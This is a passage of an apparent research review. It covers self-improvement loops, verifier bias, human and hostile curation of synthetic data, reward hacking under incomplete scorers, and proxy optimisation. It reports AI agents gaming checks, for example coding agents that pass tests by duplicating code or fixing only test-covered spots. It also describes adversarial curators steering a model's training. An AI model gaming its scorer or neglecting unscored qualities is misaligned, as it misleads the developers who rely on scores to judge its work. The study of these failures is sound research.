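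### Why a biased verifier can help at first

The first estimate comes from a limited amount of real data, so it contains random error. Filtering pulls every possible first estimate towards the same point, which reduces this random error but introduces the verifier's bias. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the first estimate and $v$ the fraction of the distance that remains after each round. With plenty of synthetic data and fairly small distances, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds is approximately

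$$v^{2k}s^2 + (1-v^k)^2\,b^2.$$

The table applies this to a first estimate from 25 real observations and a verifier with $h = 2$.

| Verifier's bias | Squared error at the start | Lowest | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | Approaches 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.008 after 6 rounds | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.029 after 1 round | 0.090 |

With a bias of 0.1, most of the early improvement lasts. With a bias of 0.3, the first round helps, but the final error is more than twice the starting error. The formula implies that retraining helps in the long run only if $b^2$ is smaller than $s^2$. The verifier therefore has to be more accurate than the data the model started from, so one that helps a weak model may harm a strong one.

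Even with an unbiased verifier, it takes several rounds to get close to the true value. Unlimited synthetic data would remove the sampling error in a single round, but the average of the accepted observations would still lie between the starting estimate and the true value.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression for 60 rounds, increasing the number of synthetic observations from 100 to 5,500. With a verifier whose bias was 1, the estimate converged to the verifier's centre instead of the truth, and it converged faster with stricter verifiers. The estimate also moved to the centre when they used randomly chosen inputs or verifiers with differently shaped acceptance regions.

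They then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. The verifier was a second network that had learned to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the generator produced new images of each digit and trained on the 10% that the verifier rated most realistic for that digit.

After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on all 60,000 images, the best generator had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. A generator trained directly on all the real images scored 17.56. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier or even declined, and without a verifier the digits became much worse. The improvement drew on extra real data, since the best verifier had seen 120 times as many real images as the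 generator.

A second measure, based on the probability the generator assigns to real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, even as the generated digits kept getting sharper. Yi and colleagues repeated this run with 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images in each successive round. Larger increases sped up the early improvement, but after 50 rounds all three runs had a loss of about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images.

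The experiment fits the theory, but the plateau may have causes other than verifier bias as the regression model defines it. The generator had seen only 500 real images, which limited its variety, and the verifier had no mechanism for preserving variety. When Yi and colleagues started from a generator trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the image distance. This lack of improvement is what we would expect if a verifier has to contain more information than the model's original data.

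In a third experiment, the researchers retrained a 135-million-parameter language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, keeping the 12.5% that shared the most words with reference summaries written by people. Scores rose and then levelled off, whereas unfiltered retraining brought no clear improvement. The final test also counted shared words, so this experiment cannot show whether the model drifted towards a flaw in that measure.

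### What more search and more data change

Lo and Zhao's agent and Yi and colleagues' regression model both approach a point that the scorer determines. More variants get the agent there faster. In the regression model, a stricter verifier speeds up the approach, while more synthetic data reduces random fluctuations around that point. In the digit experiment, more synthetic data also sped up the early improvement. None of these changes moves the point closer to the true objective.

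Search speed still matters if the loop passes close to the best split before it settles. With a target of 0.7, Lo and Zhao's agent typically passes the best split in the third generation with one variant and in the second with ten, so faster search gives developers less time to stop the loop at a good point. To recognise that point, they would need evidence about the true objective, because the proxy score keeps improving after the agent has passed the best split.

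In Lo and Zhao's model, real outcomes provide such evidence. In the regression model, real data enter only through the first estimate, and their influence fades with every round. Developers could instead add real data in each round, which makes a considerable difference when people choose the training data.

### When people choose the outputs they like

The image service Midjourney shows users four images for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of images users picked this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if developers repeatedly retrain a model on such choices.

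In their model, a curator sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much the curator likes it. Let $\pi_t(x)$ be the share of output $x$ in round $t$. When $K$ is very large, retraining on the chosen outputs gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(x) = \pi_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r}}.$$

These are replicator dynamics with $e^{r}$ as the fitness. In each round, the average of $e^{r}$ rises by its variance divided by its mean, as in Fisher's theorem. For smaller $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the increase is still at least proportional to the variance. The loop can therefore stop changing only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. They also prove that the loop converges to the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could produce.

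Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another, whereas under GRPO the most common of several equally scored answers displaces the others. In the earlier example with four answers, the wrong answer that always passed took over under GRPO, but it ends at 40% if curators like it exactly as much as the two right ones.

However, a small difference in reward breaks this kind of tie. If curators slightly prefer the wrong answer, so that its reward is 0.1 higher, its share relative to each right answer grows almost 150-fold in 50 rounds when $K$ is large. If curators consistently prefer a misaligned output to every aligned one, even slightly, the misaligned share eventually reaches 100%.

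Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a simulated curator chose 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane, according to an image classifier, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it recognised. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classes' shares of the output became more and more unequal because the classifier had higher confidence on some classes than others.

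When two thirds of each round's training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the outputs can drift from the real data. Suppose curators choose among four outputs and their choices make up a sixth of the training data. By the reasoning behind this limit, no output can become more than 2.5 times as common as in the real data, so if 2% of the real data were misaligned, the misaligned share could never exceed 5%. The limit holds only if curated outputs make up less than a quarter of the data.

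*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to groups of curators with different preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes curating with several different preferences to keep outputs diverse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies preferences that change along with the model. An early advantage can then decide which output dominates, but mixing in reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point.

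### Hostile curators

Some curators may deliberately choose bad outputs, for example to damage a competitor's model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, assume that a fraction $a$ of choices comes from hostile curators with a reward of their own. Let $g$ be $e^{r}$ for ordinary users and $\tilde g$ the same quantity for hostile ones, with bars for averages. When curators choose among many outputs, the average of $g$ changes in each round by

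$$(1-a)\,\frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\bar g} + a\,\frac{\text{Cov}(g,\tilde g)}{\bar{\tilde g}}.$$

Ordinary users raise the average through the variance, while hostile curators raise or lower it depending on the covariance between the two rewards. The model still converges to what ordinary users like best if the covariance is positive, but Wei and Zhang's guarantee no longer holds if it is negative.

A simple case shows how the misaligned share can then settle between zero and one. Suppose outputs are either good or bad, ordinary users are twice as likely to pick a given good output as a given bad one, and hostile curators have the opposite preference. The share of bad outputs stops changing at

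$$p = 3a - 1,$$

and this steady state is stable. If fewer than a third of the choices are hostile, bad outputs disappear. At 40% they settle at a fifth of all outputs, at 50% they make up half, and from two thirds upwards they take over.

In practice, a few well-chosen attacks can do more than this. Wei and Zhang retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for simulated users who ranked the ten classes from most to least preferred. Without interference, the generator produced more and more images of the favourite class. They then reversed 20% of the comparisons from which the curation system learned users' preferences. When they chose the comparisons to do the most damage, the generator mostly produced images of the three least popular classes. When they chose them at random, it still produced a reasonable number of images of the two most popular classes, although results varied widely between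 runs.

Adding real photographs in each round moved the mix of classes back towards that of the real data, but not towards what users preferred. Real data can thus limit how far a loop drifts, but they cannot supply missing information about the true objective.

### Models that train on one another's outputs

Text and images from one AI model often end up in the training data of another. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that each train on real data, outputs from both models, and human-selected outputs. They prove that the pair converges to a single stable state if enough of the data are real. In that state, more human selection for one model can make that model worse by its own users' standards.

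One reason is feedback through the other model. Suppose a text model has two properties, and its users care only about the first. Human selection directly raises the first property by 1 and lowers the second by 1. An image model trains on the text and in turn influences the text model's next version. If $\theta$ lists the text model's two properties, its next version is

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \frac17\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 3\\ 3 & 5\end{pmatrix}\theta + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

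Without human selection, both properties would settle at zero, but with it the first settles at −1 and the second at −5. Human selection raises the first property, but the fall in the second reinforces itself from round to round and pulls the first down by more.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with different numbers, but their feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would never settle. Retraining does settle with the weaker feedback used here, so the reversal does not depend on an unstable loop.

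A more obvious cause is conflict between the people doing the selecting. Zhang and colleagues retrained two image generators together, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool colours. They increased the share of human-selected images in the first generator's training data from 50% to 60%. This improved the generator by its own users' standards when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other generator. In a setting where more of them came from the other generator, the same increase made it worse.

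Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to the conflicting preferences, which can make the extra training data favour images that the first generator's users don't want. The experiment therefore supports the simpler explanation but does not show that feedback alone can reverse the effect of selection between real image generators.

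## Objectives that extend beyond what the scorer measures

Some scorers leave out part of the true objective, unlike the biased verifier that Yi and colleagues studied, which measures the right quantity but has the wrong target for it. For example, a test may stop before a slow program finishes, or there may be no test for security. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show how such an omission can let a self-improvement loop get worse while its score improves. They first prove that no fully automatic gate can judge every update correctly.

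### Why no automatic gate is always right

Moser and colleagues treat an agent and the gate as computer programs, and the gate must always stop and output "accept" or "reject". Ideally, the gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their first theorem is that no gate can do this for all possible programs. A gate can easily meet half of the goal, either by rejecting every update so that no bad one gets through or by accepting every update so that no good one is missed.

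The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself. Suppose the current agent fails its only task. The candidate also fails the task if the gate accepts it and solves the task if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The second theorem rules out even a search procedure that only has to find one improvement whenever the proposals contain one. Letting the gate choose randomly does not help, because an ordinary program could calculate the gate's probabilities and always give the likelier verdict. The candidate still exists if the gate's code is hidden, although it is harder to find.

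These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often a real gate errs, and they do not apply to a gate that consults a person. The third theorem shows that a gate can still find an improvement whenever there is one if it runs a limited number of proposals for a limited time each, although "improvement" then means a higher score within the time limit. The candidate from the first proof no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, which is too short.

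### Six tasks with a time limit

Moser and colleagues show how far the measured score can depart from the true score over successive updates. Suppose the true score counts the tasks an agent eventually solves, while the measured score counts only those it solves in time. With six tasks, their construction gives this sequence.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
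|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1–6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–3 | None | 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. The gate accepts all three updates because it had no record of the slow solutions. If we count failed tasks as misaligned behaviour, the misaligned share rises from zero to one half. No version refers to its own code or tries to deceive anyone. The construction proves that such a sequence is possible, but it doesn't show that loops tend to follow one.

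However, a time limit can only discount correct solutions, so the true score is never below the measured one and this kind of loss is bounded. After version 3 both scores are 3, so the next accepted update would have to solve at least four tasks. The loss of a quality that no test checks, such as security, is not bounded in this way.

Moser and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the agent from time to time with a larger budget. With a long enough time limit, version 0 would score 6 and version 3 only 3, and developers who had kept version 0 could return to it. But the same problem can be constructed for any limit fixed in advance, because the original agent could be even slower. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system that proposes updates adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

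More time also does not help with a quality that nobody measures. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent with more than 300 tests. One release increased the agent's use of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, by 139%, and another by 182%. Both passed every automated check because the checks tested whether the software worked and set no limit on tokens. The study does not claim that the missing limit was the only reason these increases reached users.

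### How effort moves to the scored quality

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain, among other things, why employers may pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. A bonus for the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest of it. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put developers and an AI system in these two roles. They assume five things:

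- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The scorer covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The AI system's effort responds to the score.
- Its resources are limited.
- Each new tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools, because the system can combine them well or badly.

Let $v_i$ be the importance of quality $i$ to the developers and $r_i$ its weight in the score. The alignment gap $\gamma$, between zero and one, is how far the score drives the system's behaviour in place of the true objective. The system then acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

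$$\gamma r_i + (1-\gamma)v_i \;\text{ if scored}, \qquad (1-\gamma)v_i \;\text{ if unscored}.$$

Dividing this weight by $v_i$ gives the distortion index $D_i$, which is lowest, at $1-\gamma$, for the unscored qualities. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than is best for the developers, and that the total value of the work is below the best possible.

Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between correctness, which the tests score, and security, which they do not. The two matter equally, so $v_i = 1$ for each, and the score's weight on correctness is also 1. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights on correctness and security.

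| Alignment gap γ | Effort on correctness | Effort on security | Measured quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Wang and Huang suggest calculating the distortion index before deployment, since developers can work out from a reward model's internals how strongly it responds to each quality. Developers would still have to estimate $v_i$ and $\gamma$. An index below one is supposed to predict too little effort on a quality, and an index above one too much, as when a reward model overrates pleasing the user and the AI system becomes sycophantic.

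This rule does not hold in general, because effort depends on how a quality's index compares with the others. If the tests gave correctness a weight of 0.8 and $\gamma$ were 0.5, the index for correctness would be 0.9. Yet correctness would receive 76 units of effort, far more than the ideal 50, because the index for security would be only 0.5.

### More tools, less coverage

With $T$ tools, the number of qualities is at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who measure five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage goes to zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. However, coverage may not fall much until there are many tools. If only one pair in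 ten interacts, these developers would still cover 84% of the qualities with 100 tools.

A single score for the finished task can reflect all these qualities at once if it weighs them well. Wang and Huang object that one number compresses the qualities and gives the system only one direction to optimise. But the true objective in their own model is also one number, and a system that optimised it would show no distortion, so using a single number does not by itself cause the distortion.

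Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage falls, but this does not follow from their proof. If the coding example is extended to many equally important qualities, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a weight of 1 on each scored quality, the loss is greatest when the scorer covers a third of the qualities, at 5.7% of the best possible value. At 1% coverage the loss is only 0.5%, because there are few scored qualities to draw effort away from the rest. If developers instead concentrate the same total weight on fewer qualities, the loss is 18% at one-third coverage and 80% at 1%. More tools therefore make hacking worse only if the remaining scores carry enough weight. Wang and Huang propose testing this by giving the same model different numbers of tools, but they have not run the experiment.

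### Proxies that agree with people almost everywhere

A scorer that covers everything can still fail through a rare mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as any way of valuing the world that passes a condition developers can enforce. The paper's first condition is that the AI system and people assign different values to at most a given fraction of the world's possible states. Its example is a railway junction with two switches, which has four possible settings.

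| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The two columns differ in only one row, but a system that optimises hard enough will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a proxy can lead to the worst outcome even if it differs from their values in only one state. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so developers would have to rule out even one difference among them. If people consider some states perfect, a proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if it also undervalues all of those states.

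Optimising power $k$ measures how strongly the system favours states that it values highly. One version multiplies each state's starting probability by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the state's value to the system, and rescales the results to add up to one. The next table applies this to the junction. In the second column, all four settings start equally likely. In the third, a crash has a starting probability of one in 1,000 and the other three settings are equally likely.

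| Optimising power k | True value, crash 1 in 4 at the start | True value, crash 1 in 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both columns end near zero, as the theorem requires, but the true value in the third column rises a good deal first. Developers who saw only that rise might conclude that more optimisation was safe.

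Cross and colleagues find that no such condition is strict enough in a world that varies continuously. Even if developers allow only tiny disagreements outside a tiny region, some proxy that meets the condition will have a narrow spike of high value at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues concede that this proxy is unnatural and that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

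Their last kind of proxy includes everything people care about but gives those things different weights than people do. A restaurant agent scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. The system always ends at a point where it cannot improve one attribute without reducing another. Some proxy of this kind can push true value down to a given level if and only if at least one of these points has a true value that low. In the coding example, every split of the 100 units is such a point, and the worst splits have a true value of 10. Optimising a proxy that rewards both correctness and security could therefore lose up to 29% of the best possible value.

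Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that concerns only outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They assume that random behaviour is fairly harmless but expert pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous. They also argue that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

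### From an endpoint to a path

Most of these theorems describe where optimisation ends, whereas a self-modification loop runs for a limited number of rounds. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that if a system optimises a proxy that omits some attributes and converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The paper also gives conditions under which the true value falls below any chosen level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough.

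Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that whether people end up worse off than before depends on where the process starts. In Neth's example, the true value is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, with neither attribute below zero. Optimising the proxy leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, which is a loss for people who start with 3 of each but a small gain for people who start with 2 of each. Neth therefore proposes that optimising the proxy will eventually do harm if, for some omitted attribute, every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

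*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracks the true reward during training and finds that it commonly rises at first and then falls as the proxy reward increases. The same can happen in the coding example. An agent that starts with 10 units of effort on correctness and 90 on security has a true value of 12.6. As effort moves to correctness, the value rises to 14.1 at an equal split, then falls to 10 when all the effort goes to correctness.

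| Result | What it describes | Do scored and unscored qualities compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues, repeated updates | A path, constructed step by step | Yes, each update trades one task for another |
| Wang and Huang | An endpoint for a single period | Yes, for a fixed amount of effort |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, fixed proxy | An endpoint | Yes, for limited resources |
| Cross and colleagues | An endpoint with unlimited optimising power | Not necessarily, since one wrongly valued state can be enough |
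| *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* | A path of training | Not necessarily, since the rewards may simply diverge |

A loop may not settle at Wang and Huang's endpoint. They treat $\gamma$ as fixed, but modification could change it. In the coding example, measured quality rises with $\gamma$, so a gate that compares only measured quality would keep versions with a larger $\gamma$. The system would then put less effort into security each round, until it put in almost none.

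Developers can interrupt such a path by changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value keeps rising if developers repeatedly update the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most, provided the system changes things slowly compared with the updates and doesn't waste resources. Neth objects that this requires measuring the attributes that developers left out because they were hard to measure. A more modest strategy is to stop when things get worse overall, which requires knowing only whether overall value is rising or falling. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping point from a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ, but stopping there may forgo some true reward.

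### When scored and unscored qualities improve together

Competition for effort matters less if the system becomes more capable, because an objective that gets a small share of the effort can still improve. Suppose $\gamma$ stays at 0.5 in the coding example and a modification doubles the agent's total effort. Correctness then rises from 8.9 to 12.6 and security from 4.5 to 6.3, even though security still gets only a fifth of the effort. Total effort has to reach 250 units before security is as good as it was with an equal split of the original 100.

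Work on one quality can also help another directly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Clearer code, for example, may be easier to correct and secure. Wang and Huang acknowledge that unscored qualities can benefit this way, though they expect some underinvestment to remain unless the overlap is perfect.

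Even strong selection on a flawed score can keep improving the true objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study selection that accepts only candidates scoring above a rising cutoff. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent, both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality. Among candidates above a high cutoff, average true quality is about 80% of the cutoff, so it rises as the cutoff rises. But if extreme errors are much more common and occur mainly where quality is low, average quality falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises. These results concern selection from a fixed pool, so they don't account for any new errors that modifying the candidates would introduce.

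Evidence from coding agents is mixed. In one task from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), 17 of 23 agent set-ups passed all the tests by copying a function for each new type of number, which makes the code harder to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures correctness separately from duplicated code and from how much complexity is concentrated in a few functions, because pass rates alone do not reveal these problems.

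However, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that none of the structural properties it examined predicted whether an agent's change would hinder the next task, but whether earlier tests still passed did. When they passed, the agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers' own. A scorer that reruns old tests may therefore protect later maintenance without measuring it directly. Standard evaluations don't rerun old tests, since they start each task from the developers' code and run only that task's tests. Even a growing set of tests can miss a fault for a while. One agent fixed only the places in the code that the tests covered, passed the next two rounds, and still broke code that came later.

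## When the system being improved also supplies the score

Human marks are slow and expensive to collect, and many tasks have no test suite, so developers often let a language model grade its own answers, or let the loop modify the scorer along with the agents. The scorer's accuracy then changes from round to round, which affects the misaligned share. A judge's Youden's index might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 as the model learns, making errors disappear faster, or it might fall below zero, and errors would start to spread.

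### An internal score that drifts from the true one

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) divides a self-improving system into three parts. A generator produces answers, a verifier scores them, and an updater changes the system's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One model can serve as all three.

Let $F$ be the system's true performance and $g^*$ its gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises $F$ fastest. The system cannot see $g^*$, so it moves in the direction

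$$\hat g = \rho\, g^* + \xi_G + \xi_V + b.$$

The alignment coefficient $\rho$ measures how closely the internal score follows the true one. The term $\xi_G$ is random error from generating only a limited number of answers, $\xi_V$ is random error in the scores, and $b$ is systematic error. For a checker that passes or fails answers with constant error rates, $\rho$ is Youden's index, $J$. The average score is then $\text{TPR} - Jp$, so a small change in the weights changes the average score $J$ times as much as it changes the share of right answers.

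Let $\eta$ be the step size, $L$ a limit on how sharply the slope of $F$ can change, and $N$ the combined variance of the two random errors divided by the squared length of $g^*$. Chojecki assumes that $b$ is negligible and shows that an update improves $F$ on average if

$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + N\right).$$

For small $\rho$ this gives a critical value of about $\rho_{\text{crit}} = \eta L N/2$. Below this value, improvement is no longer guaranteed, because large steps in a partly random direction can do more harm than the useful part of the update does good.

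Chojecki then lets $\rho$ fall in proportion to how far the weights move. The reasoning is that a system that keeps raising its internal score will increasingly do so in ways that don't raise the true one. Chojecki calls this rule heuristic, so the decay is an assumption of the model, not a result.

Suppose $\eta L = 0.1$ and $N = 6$, so the critical value is about 0.3. Suppose also that $\rho$ starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.02 with each update, that the length of $g^*$ stays constant, and that $F$ curves as sharply as $L$ allows. The table gives the gains in units of $\eta$ times the squared length of $g^*$.

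| Updates so far | ρ | Expected gain from the next update | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 8.7 |
| 45 | 0.0 | −0.30 | 6.6 |
| 60 | −0.3 | −0.60 | About 0 |

True performance peaks after 30 updates and returns to its starting level after 60, although the internal score can keep rising. Reducing the noise helps only a little. Averaging ten judges with independent, unbiased errors cuts the variance of the scoring error to a tenth. If that error accounted for a third of $N$, the peak would move from update 30 to update 35.

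Smaller steps help more, but they cannot prevent the decline either, because under the decay rule $\rho$ depends only on the total distance the weights have moved. It reaches zero once they have moved as far as 45 of the original updates would move them. Only a better scorer can restore $\rho$, and Chojecki suggests new human data, stronger teachers or richer verifiers. If developers used these to raise $\rho$ back to 0.9 every 20 updates, it would never fall below 0.5 and every update would still help on average.

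Chojecki also uses the inequality to explain why models that ask themselves whether an answer is correct often fail to improve. The paper assumes that $\rho$ is close to one and that the scoring noise is as large as the generation noise. This seems too optimistic about self-judging. With $\rho$ close to one, small enough steps always lead to improvement, so the noise would slow the loop but not stop it. A more serious problem is that a model may be unable to detect its own mistakes. Neither smaller steps nor more samples would remove this systematic error, which the inequality does not include.

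### A model that rewards its own confidence

Two months later, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered a more hopeful theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They studied a model that generates its own training signal in every round and proved a bound in which the influence of the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

The reward for an answer $y$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives it. This is a simplified stand-in for asking the model to grade its answers. In each round, training raises the average reward while a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the new model close to the old one. If training finds the exact optimum, then

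$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The right answer's probability falls to 31% after one round, 16% after two, 4% after three and 0.2% after four. If the right answer had started at 60%, its probability would have risen toward 100% just as fast.

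The misaligned share therefore converges to the fraction of questions on which the starting model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly on seven questions in ten, and a 40% chance on the others, where a wrong answer is more likely, the misaligned share falls from 46% to 30%. If the chance starts at 60% on only three questions in ten, the share rises from 54% to 70%. Self-rewarding can improve the model without outside information, but only when the model's most likely answers are right more often than its answers are on average.

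The theorem concerns confidence, not correctness. Let $y^*_t$ be the answer that the model finds most likely in round $t$. Fu and colleagues bound the fraction of questions on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound after $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each is

$$A\left(c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\, r^{\,T-1}\right), \qquad A = \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

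Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*_0)$ over questions, which is large if the starting model is unsure of its answers. With $c = 0.25$ and $n = 40{,}000$, each extra round divides the second term by about ten. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The class of models that training can reach contains the optimum for the model's own reward.
- The favourite answer has a probability of at least $c$ on every question and in every round.
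- The favourite is always ahead of the runner-up, by at least $\gamma$ in log probability.
- The KL penalty is weak, with a strength of at most about $1/\sqrt n$.

None of these assumptions involves the right answer, so the theorem holds even for a model that gives the highest probability to a wrong answer on every question. The result is hopeful because it defines success as the model's confidence in its own answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit an external preference and describe the later rounds as efficient learning. But the reward in those rounds is still the model's own log probability, so no information about the true objective enters then either.

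The starting model's confidence has some lasting influence because the minimum $c$ includes the starting model. This means $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the decaying term is never larger than the permanent one. A starting model with very low confidence also makes the permanent term large.

### The gap between answering and judging

A model may be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treats this difference as what drives self-improvement. In the experiments, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the model writes 16 answers to each question and judges each one. It discards those it judges to be poor, then trains on the remaining answer with the highest length-adjusted probability.

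The solver uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log probability of an ordinary answer, and the verifier uncertainty $U_v$ is the same average for the selected answers. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap $G = U_s - U_v$:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG-b),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants and $\alpha > \beta$. The solver therefore catches up, and the gap shrinks exponentially to $b/k$, where improvement stops. The solver's uncertainty levels off at

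$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac bk\right).$$

Suppose the two uncertainties start at 60 and 40, $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, and $b$ is zero. Both then approach 20. Sun and colleagues measured a decay rate of 0.244 per epoch (one pass through the training questions) for a model with one billion parameters. At that rate, the gap between the two uncertainties shrinks by 22% per epoch. After ten epochs the solver's uncertainty is 23.5, so most of the possible improvement has happened.

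Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties well, explaining over 90% of the variation for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, across ten epochs on two sets of mathematics problems. This supports the predicted shape, but many processes that slow down and stop would produce similar curves. Each fit also used all the epochs, so it did not test whether the first few could predict the plateau.

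A model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on the harder problems and from 73% to 89% on the easier ones, but two older Phi models lost accuracy on the harder problems after several epochs while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suggest that the selected answers may have been wrong ones that the models were confident in, as in the example with a 60% wrong answer.

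The judge can also get worse. When Llama-3.2-3B judged its own answers to the easier problems as true or false, the selected answers became less accurate during training. After eight epochs, they were less accurate than ordinary answers. Sun and colleagues think the adjustment for length favoured long, repetitive answers. Their equations describe uncertainty, so they cannot show this reversal.

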